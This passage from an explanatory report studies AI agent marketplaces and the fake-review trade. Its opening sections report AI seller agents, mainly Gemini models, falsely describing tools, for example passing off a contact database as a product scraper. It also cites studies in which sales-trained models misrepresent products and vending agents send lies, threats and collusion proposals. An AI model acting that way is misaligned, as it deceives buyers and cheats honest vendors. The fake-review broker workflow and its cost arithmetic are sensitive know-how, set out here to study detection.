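The contact database shows how well this worked. Claude Code never chose it under its original description. In round four its Gemini seller began to present it as a product scraper, and it then won up to 53 of the 360 choices in a round, although it answered none of the questions. The seller twice went back to describing it as a database of sellers, and both times sales dropped to zero until the seller copied the product scrapers again. Claude Opus 5, selling the same tool, opened its final description by saying the tool covered sellers and suppliers, "not products", and made no sales.

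Several of the researchers work at Google, which makes the model that performed worst, so bias towards their employer can't explain the result. A Gemini model also counted the claims, but a second count by Claude Opus 5 agreed with it on at least 97% of decisions in a random sample.

### Why mild optimization can help buyers

In 11 of the 16 markets with mild toolflation, buyers ended up succeeding more often than they had with the vendors' own descriptions. The biggest gains were on Instagram, where Claude Code's success rose from 74% to around 90% under three of the four models. The highest possible success rate there was 94%.

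Between a fifth and a third of the original descriptions made blanket promises such as "all fields", which are too vague to help an agent that needs a follower count. Most of the four models replaced many of these promises with lists of specific facts, and buyers then made fewer mistakes when choosing among the tools that worked. The 300-character limit probably also helped. Claude's sellers exceeded it more than 1,600 times and had to cut, so including one fact often meant leaving out another, which is close to the kind of concession that makes praise credible. But a length limit alone doesn't keep descriptions honest, since Gemini's sellers had the same limit and filled the space with false claims.

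The new descriptions were still less accurate than the originals. But buyers were not much worse off, because a false claim about one fact hurts only those who ask for that fact and pick that tool. And the tools that gained sales could answer most questions anyway.

The vendor of the best tool could still lose heavily. When GPT-5.6 Sol was selling on Amazon, that tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's. Codex's success fell by six points, to 83%, the rate a buyer would get by always using the second-best tool. A platform that tracked only buyers' success would have seen only this small drop, even though the best tool's vendor had lost nearly all of Codex's business to an inferior product.

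### One added sentence

The researchers reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with Claude Code as the buyer and told sellers to describe only what the tool returns. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller model, buyers' success rate in the last five rounds was 94%, compared with 41% without that instruction. Unsupported claims fell from 3.9 per description to 0.8. When the instructions instead stressed that revenue depended entirely on being selected, the success rate fell to 30% and the descriptions became almost identical. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed under either wording.

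The sentence is easy to add, but each vendor writes its own agent's instructions, and the vendor of the contact database would give up all its sales by including it. Such a sentence also doesn't always work. Tang and colleagues note that the merchant agents in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) invented product attributes even when told to be honest.

### Other experiments with competing sellers

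*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win sales. The models wrote pitches for Amazon electronics, 20 simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches, and each model then trained on the winners. The simulated customers preferred the trained Llama's pitches about 56% of the time, and people in a separate test did too. Misrepresentation also rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone.

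The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the larger sales gain increased Llama's misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14% rise was from 2.3% of Llama's pitches to 2.6%, which is within the variation between repeated measurements. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half under one method, from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its sales barely changed. The results suggest that training on sales can make a model less truthful, but they don't show that false claims increase sales. The Gemini sellers made far more false claims without any extra training.

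*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents ran vending-machine businesses for a year, competing for the same customers. The agents emailed one another about prices, stock and payments, with no instructions about how to behave. Of 2,583 emails from 13 models, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude, and about two thirds of those contained false claims. Receiving such an email raised the odds of sending one back by 65%. If the same holds for listings, one dishonest seller could make the others more dishonest, much as the Gemini sellers copied whichever tools sold best.

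Some of this may be carelessness. The models' visible reasoning rarely confirmed an intent to deceive in the emails with false claims. The count ranged from none of 131 emails to five of 105, depending on which AI model judged the reasoning, and Li and colleagues had only summaries of it. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their own bank records, and in 73% of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. A buyer who relies on a false statement suffers the same loss whether the seller lied or got its accounts wrong, so defences that depend on proving intent would miss much of the problem.

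In all three studies, competing agents made false claims without being told to. In the two that compared many models, the rate depended heavily on which model was selling. In the vending simulation, rates ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% of a model's emails and differed more between versions from the same company than between companies. A vendor therefore can't assume that a model will sell honestly just because an earlier model from the same company did.

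The studies differ on whether competition makes things steadily worse. In the vending simulation, the odds of a misaligned email fell by about a tenth with each simulated month. Those agents dealt with the same counterparties all year, whereas the tool buyers started over with every question. This may explain part of the difference, though Li and colleagues could not identify the cause of the decline.

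### Was the sellers' restraint the buyers' only protection?

Tang and colleagues conclude that only the seller agents' restraint protected buyers in the mild markets. This is hard to dispute within their experiment, because every model had the same incentive and information, inflated claims clearly could be profitable, and adding one sentence about honesty restored the market that had collapsed. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed mild even under pressure, which suggests that it was holding back rather than failing to notice the opportunity. However, each model ran inside its own company's agent software, which may account for some of the restraint.

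But restraint was the only protection partly because the researchers had removed the others. They did this to make sure any change in buyers' choices came from the descriptions. A real market would usually show prices, names and usage counts, though not all of these would have helped.

Vendors' names would probably have helped most, if buyers could remember them. The experiment ended each session as soon as the buyer picked a tool, so no buyer found out that the contact database had failed. An agent that kept a record of failures would soon have stopped using it. But names can also hurt newcomers. In *Incumbent Advantage*, a familiar brand won every recommendation until the product text included endorsements, which could be fabricated.

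Usage counts from the experiment would have steered buyers away from the useless tools at first, since nobody chose those tools under their original descriptions. But counts from the real store would have misled buyers. The researchers had picked each platform's ten tools by their number of recent users, and four of the Amazon ten could answer none of the questions. People presumably used those tools for other tasks, such as finding contacts in the contact database. Once false claims start winning sales, they also raise the usage count.

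Wang tested ratings more directly in an exploratory experiment. Showing star ratings reduced the share of choices going to the tool with the sales-heavy description by 13 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. This benefit depends on the ratings being genuine. Sellers may also lie despite such signals. Tang and colleagues report in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) that sellers still advertised high quality and shipped low quality when buyers could see each seller's reputation, its price and whether it offered a warrant.

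Flexible prices might have made the collapse worse. At 30% success, a call to a tool is worth about a third of what it was worth at 89%. If prices fell in proportion while the best tool's share dropped from 63% to 11%, its vendor would keep about 6% of its original revenue. Some vendors would then quit, as Akerlof's argument would lead us to expect, but vendors in the experiment could not.

Showing buyers the list of inputs each tool accepts might have been a better safeguard than any of these. The contact database takes a category and a country, not a particular product, so a buyer who saw its inputs would have had good reason to doubt its description as a product scraper. Agents normally see this list when they connect to a tool. Shoppers have no equivalent for a water bottle, so the platform's ability to check claims matters more there.

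The experiment also gave all ten sellers in a market the same model. Real vendors choose their own, and those with the worst products have the most to gain from an unrestrained model. The contact database earned nothing when described honestly, so its vendor gained from every sale won with false claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies senders who face a penalty for lying. A restrained model acts like such a penalty, but the vendor can avoid it by switching models. Nobody has yet measured how much one unrestrained seller would take from nine restrained ones.

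## What does the trade in fake reviews show about when manipulation pays?

A fake review on Amazon costs the seller about as much as the product, while a false line in a listing costs almost nothing. Amazon labels a review "verified purchase" when the reviewer bought the item there, so a paid reviewer has to buy the product to get the label, and the seller has to reimburse them. Researchers have observed this trade directly, so they have real figures for most terms in the gain from manipulation through fake reviews.

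### Sellers, brokers and reviewers

Oak and Shafiq (2021), in *The Fault in the Stars*, posed as shoppers willing to write reviews, obtained lists of about 1,600 products from brokers, and surveyed 38 brokers and 36 reviewers. A typical deal works like this:

1. A seller hires a broker, who posts a photo of the product in a private Facebook group.
2. A reviewer finds the product on Amazon by searching for keywords, because a direct link might look suspicious. The reviewer pays full price and sends the broker a screenshot of the order.
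3. At least ten days later, the reviewer posts a five-star review, preferably with photos.
4. Once the review is live, the seller refunds the reviewer through PayPal and pays the broker.

The brokers lived in Pakistan and Bangladesh and earned an average of $4.42 per review. The reviewers lived in the US, the UK and Canada, all had university degrees, and mostly wanted free products. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) counted about 23 fake-review groups at a time in 2020, each with an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests a day. About 15% of the products came with a cash payment, averaging $6.24, on top of the refund.

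Reviewers also try to look like ordinary customers, and this hurts sellers who have nothing to do with the trade. Eleven of the 36 reviewers told Oak and Shafiq that they had left bad reviews on products they bought for themselves, even when the products were good, so that their profiles would not contain only praise.

The participants also cheat one another. Fifteen brokers had encountered reviewers who took the seller's refund and then returned the product to Amazon for a second refund. Seventeen reviewers had encountered brokers who gave the seller their own PayPal details and kept the refund. Nine respondents had encountered a third scam, in which a seller poses as a competitor, offers the competitor's product for review and never pays. The angry reviewer then returns the product and gives it one star.

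That last scam is a cheap way to attack a rival because the reviewer pays for it. Normally, a seller who wants a fake bad review has to pay the rival's full price, and any sales the rival loses are spread over many other products. This probably explains why He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, saw sellers buying only praise for themselves.

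### What a campaign does to ratings and sales

Early studies had to infer the presence of fake reviews. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared hotels' reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, which required a booking. If fake reviews explain the difference between the sites, it should be largest where owners have most to gain. They found patterns consistent with more self-promotion by independent hotels whose owners had only one property, and with more attacks on those hotels' neighbours. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, treated reviews caught by Yelp's filter as fake. Restaurants with weak reputations were more likely to have fake praise, and those with more competitors were more likely to receive fake criticism. Both studies measure fraud by proxy, and Yelp's filter may make more mistakes about some kinds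 of restaurant than others.

Sherry He and colleagues could see the deals directly. Their assistants sampled about 1,500 products from the Facebook groups between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers then tracked these products and 2,714 close competitors on Amazon.

In the first two weeks of a fake-review campaign, the average rating of new reviews rose by about 0.11 stars, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The rating gain disappeared within two to four weeks, and sales fell once the seller stopped recruiting reviewers, but the products still ranked higher in Amazon's search results two months after the campaign ended.

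These changes alone don't show that fake reviews raised sales, because many sellers cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, and some of the extra sales were the reviewers' own purchases. But in mid-March 2020, Amazon suddenly deleted thousands of reviews. The sellers of 74 products in the sample had begun recruiting reviewers around then, so they got little for their money. He and colleagues compared these products with those whose sellers had recruited at other times.

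Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. Campaigns that escaped the purge left products with a rank number about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been. The paper's figure of 45.5% is the same gap expressed as a percentage of the lower rank number. Rank numbers rose by 22% for products whose campaigns were caught in the purge, so sellers are partly buying protection from a decline that has already begun. The comparison group is small, and its products were older and had more reviews, although the researchers used matching to reduce these differences.

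Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited reviewers. The deleted reviews had been up for a median of 53 days and a mean of over 100, while half of all campaigns lasted six days or less. This delay helps explain why Oak and Shafiq, who tracked products for only six weeks, found that nearly half of them lost no reviews.

### Which sellers cheat most

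Sherry He and colleagues found that products' share of one-star reviews rose after their fake-review campaigns ended, most sharply for new products. Among products that had been on Amazon for under 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of reviews were one-star two months after it stopped. In theory, fake reviews could help buyers discover good new products that have no reputation, and a seller might buy a few much as it might buy advertising. But genuine customers should then have been pleased with what they got, and the rise in one-star reviews shows the opposite.

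However, only 94 of the 1,500 products began recruiting in their first month on Amazon, and almost none came from a well-known brand. The products averaged 4.4 stars at the start, compared with 4.2 for competing products, which seems to contradict the finding that restaurants with weak reputations cheat more.

The likely explanation is that many of those ratings were already inflated. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) estimated that 47% of the same products' reviews were fake. Removing the fakes would have lowered the products' ratings by an average of 0.7 stars. As a measure of quality, they put the chance that a genuine reviewer is fully satisfied at 41% for products with fake reviews and 64% for the others.

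### What buyers and honest sellers lose

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, measured the direct harm to shoppers. They asked 10,000 people in the UK to choose among five equally priced products on an imitation of Amazon. One product was better than the rest, one was worse and three were average. Some people, chosen at random, saw fake reviews. The fake reviews led more people to choose worse products, at a cost of about 12 cents for every dollar spent. A short lesson on fake reviews reduced the harm by 44%.

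Fake reviews were more likely to mislead frequent Amazon users. Robert Metcalfe, one of the researchers, suggested in Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022) that these users shop faster and trust the site more.

Fake reviews can also harm buyers by making them distrust honest reviews. To measure this distrust, Gandhi and colleagues showed 401 people real product pages and paid them for accurate guesses about whether each product's seller had bought reviews. The average guess was 42% for products whose sellers had and 39% for the rest. In a second survey, people who read the reviews did no better. Shoppers know that fakes are common but can't tell which products have them, so they suspect honest sellers almost as much as dishonest ones.

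The researchers put these beliefs into a model of Amazon's market and simulated it with and without fake reviews, and with and without distrust. Prices could adjust in each case.

| Simulated market | Change in buyers' welfare |
|---|---|
| Fake reviews, but shoppers trust all reviews | −0.79% |
| No fake reviews, but shoppers still distrust reviews | +0.15% |
| Fake reviews and distrust together | −0.68% |

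Distrust slightly helps buyers because it makes good ratings less valuable, so sellers have to compete more on price. When the researchers held prices fixed, buyers lost 0.04% from distrust alone. With both effects present, the average loss was about 15 cents per shopper, although the draft's introduction puts it at 24 cents. The average loss is much less than 12 cents on the dollar, partly because it covers the whole market, where honest products make most of the sales.

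Fake reviews hurt honest sellers much more than buyers. In the simulated market, where shoppers spend about $186 million, honest sellers lose about $4.3 million in profit and buyers lose about $1.1 million. Sellers who buy reviews gain $3.7 million, before subtracting the cost of the reviews. Their unit sales are 25% higher than they would be without fake reviews, or 27% higher in a 2025 version of the study, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*.

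### When a perfect score becomes less credible

Platforms often reward high ratings with badges or better placement. In *Suspicious Perfection*, Nguyen (2026) shows mathematically that such rewards can make ratings less informative, even if buyers know exactly how sellers cheat.

In Nguyen's numerical example, half of the sellers are good and half are bad. Their honest ratings fall between 4.4 and 5.0, and good sellers tend to have higher ratings. Any seller can pay for fake reviews to raise its displayed rating. A seller needs eleven fake reviews per honest review to go from 4.4 to 5.0, but only one per honest review to go from 4.9 to 5.0. Fake reviews cost some sellers less than others. Buyers judge a rating by what share of the sellers displaying it are good.

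If the platform gives no extra reward for a 5.0, a 5.0 is always more credible than a 4.9. If it weren't, nobody would pay to raise a 4.9 to a 5.0, so only sellers who had honestly earned a 5.0 would display it, which would make it more credible.

A bonus for displaying a 5.0 rating changes this. In the table, a bonus of 1 equals the most a seller could gain by moving buyers from certainty that the seller is bad to certainty that the seller is good.

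| Bonus for a 5.0 | Good sellers among those showing 4.9 | Good sellers among those showing 5.0 | Sellers showing 5.0 | Value of ratings to buyers (no bonus = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 79% | 16% | 100 |
| 2 | 80% | 65% | 50% | 85 |
| 16 | 81% | 53% | 93% | 17 |
| 40 | 81% | 50% | 99.5% | 2 |

As the bonus grows, sellers stop paying for a 4.9 and pay for a 5.0 instead. Only sellers who honestly earned a 4.9 still show that score, so it becomes trustworthy again, but buyers rarely see it. Meanwhile, sellers of every kind move to 5.0, until the average seller with that score is no better than the market average. Even buyers who discount a 5.0 correctly can't tell which sellers honestly earned it. In this example, a 5.0 becomes less credible than a 4.9 at a bonus of about 0.65. More generally, a large enough bonus always causes this reversal if an honest second-highest score indicates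 an above-average seller.

In ACES, the mock shop described earlier, an "Overall Pick" badge made a product about two to four times as likely to be chosen. If a platform awards such a badge for a high rating, sellers have a strong reason to buy that rating.

The model assumes that cheating costs the same for good and bad sellers with the same honest rating. In practice, a badly made product often has a bigger margin, which makes fake reviews more profitable. Bad sellers would then be more likely to leave the 4.9 group, which would probably strengthen the reversal.

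Shoppers in Gandhi and colleagues' survey were most suspicious of the highest ratings, but a high rating was a poor sign of cheating, so their suspicion penalised many good sellers. These findings don't justify telling a buyer agent to avoid perfect scores.

### How many sales must a fake review bring?

He and colleagues calculate the cost of one fake review as follows:

cost = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission) + any cash for the reviewer

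The seller gets most of the refund back from the sale itself, so it loses only the fees and the product. The researchers use 6.56% for sales tax, 2.9% for PayPal and 8% for Amazon's commission in the cheaper categories.

The two water bottles from the previous section both sell for $25. The sound one costs $15 to make and the one that warps costs $11. A fake review of the sound bottle costs $19.37, or $23.79 with the broker's average fee. Each genuine sale earns $8 after Amazon's commission, so the review has to bring in about three extra sales to cover its cost. A fake review of the warping bottle costs $19.79 with the fee, and each genuine sale earns $12, so fewer than two extra sales are enough. The seller of the worse bottle has the stronger incentive to cheat because that bottle costs less to make.

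An average campaign lasts 23 days and adds nearly six reviews a week, or about 20 in total. That costs $476 for the sound bottle and $396 for the warping one. Suppose each bottle normally sells 40 units a week, and the campaign raises sales by 25% for 53 days, the median time before Amazon deletes a fake review. That adds about 76 sales. After the cost of the campaign, the sound bottle's seller gains $130 and the warping bottle's seller $513.

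The table shows how many units a bottle must normally sell each week for the campaign to break even.

| Situation | Sound bottle | Warping bottle |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 31 | 17 |
| Amazon deletes the reviews after 14 days | 119 | 66 |
| Each reviewer also wants $15 in cash | 51 | 31 |
| Buyers respond half as strongly | 63 | 35 |

Faster deletion has the largest effect here because there is so much room for improvement. Even a $15 payment, the highest that He and colleagues saw, doesn't double the break-even point. The warping bottle keeps its advantage in every row.

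The 25% figure is probably too high for a campaign of this size. It matches the rise from 16 to 20 units a week in He and colleagues' data, but that rise includes the reviewers' own purchases. Gandhi and colleagues' similar figure reflects all the fake reviews a product has accumulated. However, the example leaves out the lasting improvement in search position, which could bring sales after the reviews are gone.

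It also leaves out penalties, which were rare. Amazon removed only 20 of the 1,600 products Oak and Shafiq studied in six weeks, or 1.25%. If that is the chance of being caught, it would take a penalty of about $41,000 to deter the warping bottle's seller from a campaign worth $513. US fines can now exceed that amount, but they deter only sellers who expect to pay them.

### What changes when AI writes or reads the reviews

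AI can write a convincing review for almost nothing, but that saves little because most of the $23.79 pays for the bottle and the fees, which stay the same whoever writes the text. AI does make long reviews easier to produce, which would help the trade, since five of Oak and Shafiq's reviewers ignored brokers' advice on length because they found long fake praise hard to write. Software might also do the brokers' work, but even if it did so for free, the sound bottle's break-even point would fall only from 31 sales a week to 26.

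The saving is much larger where people can post reviews without buying anything. At an invented total cost of $1 per fake review, 20 of them pay off for a sound bottle that normally sells two units a week. A buyer agent that gives unverified reviews the same weight as verified ones therefore makes cheating far cheaper.

An agent that reads reviews or ratings may also respond more strongly than a person would. If a bottle has 100 reviews averaging 4.4 stars, adding 20 five-star reviews raises its rating to 4.5. In ACES, a 0.1-star gain would raise sales of a product with a 10% share by at least 54%. If agents made all the purchases and responded this way, the break-even point would fall to about 15 sales a week for the sound bottle and 8 for the warping one. An agent with more information than the ACES agents had might put less weight on the rating.

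How strongly agents respond to reviews probably matters more than whether they doubt them. In Gandhi and colleagues' simulation, cheating sellers' unit sales rose by 28% when shoppers trusted every review, compared with 25% when shoppers had their usual doubts. Replacing these doubtful shoppers with agents that trust every review but respond just as strongly would therefore help cheaters only a little.

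Summarising reviews can increase the influence of fake ones. In a preliminary draft, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) studied the summaries Amazon introduced in August 2023. Amazon's system first finds the themes that reviews mention most, then works out whether the reviews that mention them are positive. Fake reviewers often know little about the product and repeat generic praise, so their reviews contain more of the common themes. A genuine customer who describes an unusual fault may have no effect on the summary.

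Zhai and Ching found that products likely to have fake reviews received more positive review summaries than other products with the same average rating. After the summaries appeared, the sales ranks of products with low credibility grades improved by an average of 20%, while those of products sold by Amazon itself worsened by about 10%. The grades came from a website that estimates how trustworthy reviews are, so some products may be in the wrong group. The two groups' sales might also have diverged for other reasons. People read these summaries, so the study doesn't measure how a buyer agent would choose, but an agent that condensed reviews in the same way would give fake reviews the same extra weight.

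An agent could also judge the credibility of ratings better than people do. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a large number of reviews is one of the best signs that a rating is credible, yet the shoppers surveyed paid little attention to it. ACES doesn't show whether agents can recognise fake reviews, because its agents weren't given any.

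## How well can fake reviews be detected, and what do the errors cost?

A platform can look for signs of fake reviews in the text, in the reviewer's behaviour over time, and in the network that links reviewers to products. Text is the easiest of these to disguise, and text detectors often fail on reviews unlike their training data. The links are the hardest to disguise, because a seller can hide them only by finding new reviewers.

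### What a fraudster must spend to hide

A text detector looks for generic praise, telltale words or reviews that resemble one another. A language model can, at almost no cost, rewrite a review to avoid all of these.

Behaviour takes time and sometimes money to fake. A burst of five-star reviews after a long gap looks suspicious, so a careful seller has to spread the campaign over months and wait longer for the extra sales. Account profiles also help identify fakes. *Combat AI With AI* (Gambetti and Han, 2023) cites earlier research in which spammers' accounts had fewer friends, photos and past reviews than genuine ones. A paid reviewer who shops on Amazon anyway already has a convincing history, but someone running fake identities has to pay for purchases that make each one look genuine.

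In the network, two products are linked if the same person has reviewed both. Most products draw their reviews from millions of customers, so they share few reviewers. Products whose sellers recruit from the same Facebook groups share many, and a seller can avoid this only by using reviewers who never work for anyone else. In 2020, these groups had at most 370,000 members in total and received about 13,000 review requests a day. If one request in ten led to a review and nobody wrote more than one, the groups would run out of reviewers in about nine months.

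### Testing the signals on known buyers of fake reviews

He and colleagues could compare these signals fairly because they had seen which sellers were recruiting. They trained a classifier to judge whole products rather than single reviews, using 80% of those sellers' products and competing products, and tested it on the rest.

| Information used | Fake-review buyers caught | Competitors flagged | AUC |
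|---|---|---|---|
| Text: the 1,000 most distinctive words | 56% | 7% | 0.857 |
| Ratings, timing, review lengths and similar data | 75% | 14% | 0.874 |
| Network | 80% | 16% | 0.890 |
| All of these, plus images | 83% | 12% | 0.932 |

AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random fake-review buyer higher than a random competitor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Network features perform only slightly better than ratings and timing, but the stronger argument for using them is that their advantage should last. Two network measures alone gave an AUC of 0.879. These were the clustering coefficient, which measures how often a product's neighbours are also linked to each other, and eigenvector centrality, which is high when a product is linked to other well-linked products. Both depend on whom other sellers hire, so one seller can't change them by editing its own reviews.

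A platform without a list of known cheats can still use the network. He and colleagues sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters without telling the software which ones had bought reviews. Two clusters, which together held 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of those suspected of buying reviews. However, the researchers identified the suspects with their own classifier, which relies heavily on the same network measures, so this is partly a test of the method against itself.

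The false alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests. If the 12% false-alarm rate is right and one product in ten on a platform buys reviews, the full classifier would flag 83 buyers and 107 honest sellers among 1,000 products. The 12% may be too high, because some flagged competitors could have bought reviews where the researchers weren't looking.

Network signals also help against fake identities run by AI agents. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) combined review text with links and timing, and beat the best text-only detector by 10.9 percentage points on one kind of AI-agent attack. An agent can give each account a different writing style, but the accounts still all have to review the product they are promoting.

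### Why text detection looked better than it was

People are poor at spotting fake reviews. In the studies that Gambetti and Han summarise, human accuracy ranged from 52% to 65%, and the top figure was for the best single judge. Automated detectors seemed far more accurate, scoring above 85% as early as 2011 and about 97% later.

Much of that lead came from the test data. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect human lies in text, most commonly fake reviews. A quarter of the 289 reports used the same collections, which paired genuine TripAdvisor reviews with fakes that researchers had paid online workers to write. A classifier could score well on these by distinguishing travellers from paid workers, without learning anything about lying.

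Across 3,653 models, accuracy averaged 74.4% when half the texts were deceptive. Large language models did no better than simpler methods, though researchers had mostly prompted them without training them for the task. Accuracy fell by up to 4.7 points on a new dataset. When 90% of the texts were of one kind, the models averaged 83.6%, below the 90% they would have got by always guessing the more common kind.

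### AI-written reviews

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, mixed 25 Amazon reviews with 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model, prompted to vary its style and make occasional typing mistakes. The 288 people who judged them were right 50.8% of the time. Seven leading models of early 2025 scored between 36% and 50% and caught only about 9% of the fakes; Grok-3 classified every review as real.

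People were suspicious of glowing reviews, including real ones, while the models were more likely to label long reviews as real. This made the models more accurate on real reviews and less accurate on fakes. The test used only fifty reviews, and much stronger models have since replaced these. But a buyer agent with the same bias would give the most weight to long reviews, and AI can easily make a fake review longer.

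Detectors trained to spot fake reviews do much better on familiar material than general-purpose ones. *Can You Really Trust That Review?* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2025) introduces a detector that learns each language model's style from a few labelled examples. It was 96% to 98% accurate on product, restaurant and hotel reviews. Binoculars, a general-purpose detector, scored only about 50% on those three sets, though it scored 89% on the researchers' own collection.

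*Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) tested how well a detector trained on AI-written Google reviews handles unfamiliar text. Its F1 score, which combines missed fakes and false alarms in one figure, was 99.98% on similar reviews. It stayed above 99% on reviews from three models that were not in the training data, when those models received the same prompts. On AI-written film reviews from another collection, it was 41%. The detector may have learned the style those prompts produce more than any general mark of AI writing, and a fraudster won't use the researchers' prompts. Another detector in the paper, trained on news articles, labelled every Google review AI-written, including all the human ones.

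Research on AI-written scientific peer reviews measures missed fakes and false accusations separately. The detector in *Sem-Detect* (2026) caught 91% of AI-written reviews from familiar models, 67% from new models, and 65% when the prompts changed too. In every test, at least 93% of the reviews it flagged were AI-written, so the decline came from missed fakes rather than more false accusations. Another detector, *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)* (2026), caught 99.7% on familiar data but 5% on a different dataset, both at a 1% false-alarm rate.

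There is little evidence on languages other than English. Both collections of AI-written product and business reviews are entirely in English, as were 82% of the datasets that Loconte and colleagues reviewed. Loconte and colleagues also cite work in which some signs of lying carried over to new subjects only within the same language.

Signs of AI-written reviews have appeared outside the laboratory. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. Trustpilot lets people review a business with or without a verified purchase. They compared reviews from the weeks before and after OpenAI released models or cut prices. The average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about a third of a percentage point. New models drove the change more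 than lower prices did.

The researchers suspect that firms were attacking rivals. That would make economic sense, because a firm can post an unverified attack without buying the rival's product, which it would have to do on Amazon. But genuine customers with complaints may also have found the new models useful. Trustpilot's filter may remove fake praise more reliably than fake criticism, which would hide some self-promotion from the study.

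### AI wording doesn't make a review false

Deleting every review that sounds AI-written would miss much of the fraud and remove honest customers' reviews, particularly those from people who need help with their writing. A customer whose bottle leaked may ask a chatbot to tidy up her complaint, and the complaint is still true. Even a perfect AI detector would not flag a fake review that a paid reviewer typed himself, and the trade in fake Amazon reviews relied on people like him.

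Researchers have begun trying to tell AI-generated opinions from human opinions that AI has put into words. *PeerReveal* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) compares the claims in a peer review with those that AI systems make about the same paper. Its detector had an F1 score of 70.5% on a varied test set, which rose to 82.4% after it was trained against a model that produced harder examples. Product reviews give such a method fewer distinctive claims to compare, because two honest buyers of the same product may well make the same remarks, and so may a chatbot that has read the listing.

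### Yelp changes its mind

Yelp sorts reviews into "Recommended" and "Not Recommended". Readers can still see the second group, but it is less prominent and doesn't count towards a business's rating. *Reviews in motion* (Amos, Maio and Mittal, 2022) compared a 2012 copy of the reviews of about 200 Chicago businesses with the same reviews in 2020. Yelp had reclassified 8.7% of them. It had moved 41.3% of the reviews that were "Not Recommended" in 2012 to "Recommended", and 3.9% of the "Recommended" reviews to "Not Recommended".

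The 41.3% is not a false-alarm rate, because Yelp also hides reviews that a business solicited or that seem unhelpful, and it may learn more about a reviewer later. If the 2020 decisions are correct, the counts imply that the 2012 filter caught 69% of the bad reviews and wrongly hid 6% of the good ones. But the later decisions contain mistakes too. In a larger Chicago sample, Yelp switched more than 1,200 reviews back and forth between hidden and visible at least twice over 11 months. These problems weaken studies that treat Yelp's hidden reviews as known fakes, including the restaurant study in the previous section.

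Yelp tends to classify reviewers rather than individual reviews. When someone with several reviews had one reclassified, all of that person's reviews ended up in the same group about four fifths of the time. One person had 18 reviews hidden and later restored. Another had a review hidden until after posting three more. An honest newcomer's reviews can therefore stay hidden for months, while the experienced paid reviewers that He and colleagues found have the long records that help reviews pass such a filter.

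Reclassifying reviews also affects businesses. One business's rating rose from 3.5 to 4.5 stars without any new reviews. Reclassification was more common in poorer and less densely populated areas, where businesses also had fewer reviews, so each mistake matters more.

### A thousand reviews, a hundred of them fake

Suppose a platform has 1,000 reviews, of which 100 are fake. The table shows what different filters would do. The last row shows the average text classifier from Loconte and colleagues, assuming it is equally accurate on true and false reviews.

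| Filter | Fakes removed | Genuine reviews removed | Fake share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches 90%, 5% false alarms | 90 | 45 | 1.2% |
| Catches 60%, 5% false alarms | 60 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Catches 74%, 26% false alarms | 74 | 230 | 3.7% |

The drop from 90% to 60% resembles *Sem-Detect*'s decline on new models. Genuine reviewers lose as much as before, and the share of remaining reviews that are fake nearly quadruples. The platform may not notice, because it sees only the reviews it removes. Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, 90% of them automatically, according to TechInformed, but we can't tell from that figure how many it missed. The consumer group Which? set up a fake business on Google, and the reviews it had arranged appeared despite automated checks.

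The balance also depends on how common fakes are. If only 20 of the 1,000 reviews were fake, the better filter would remove 18 fakes and 49 genuine reviews.

A filter that misses many fake reviews can still deter sellers if each review is expensive to post. A seller who wants 20 fake reviews to stay up must post 50 if the platform immediately deletes 60%, or 200 if it deletes 90%. At $23.79 each, the price for the sound water bottle in the previous section, those would cost about $1,190 or $4,760, while the campaign brought in roughly $600. If a fake review costs $1 and needs no purchase, the seller can afford even 200. Detection and purchase verification therefore work much better together than either does alone.

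### Delete, down-weight or label?

The 45 genuine reviews lost to the filter matter most if they differ from the other genuine reviews. Suppose the genuine reviews average 4.20 stars and all the fakes give five. The table shows the product's rating after the better filter has flagged 135 reviews. A flagged review has a one-in-three chance of being genuine, so one option is to give it a third of the normal weight.

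| Treatment of flagged reviews | Rating if the 45 genuine ones are typical | Rating if all 45 give one star |
|---|---|---|
| Count in full | 4.28 | 4.28 |
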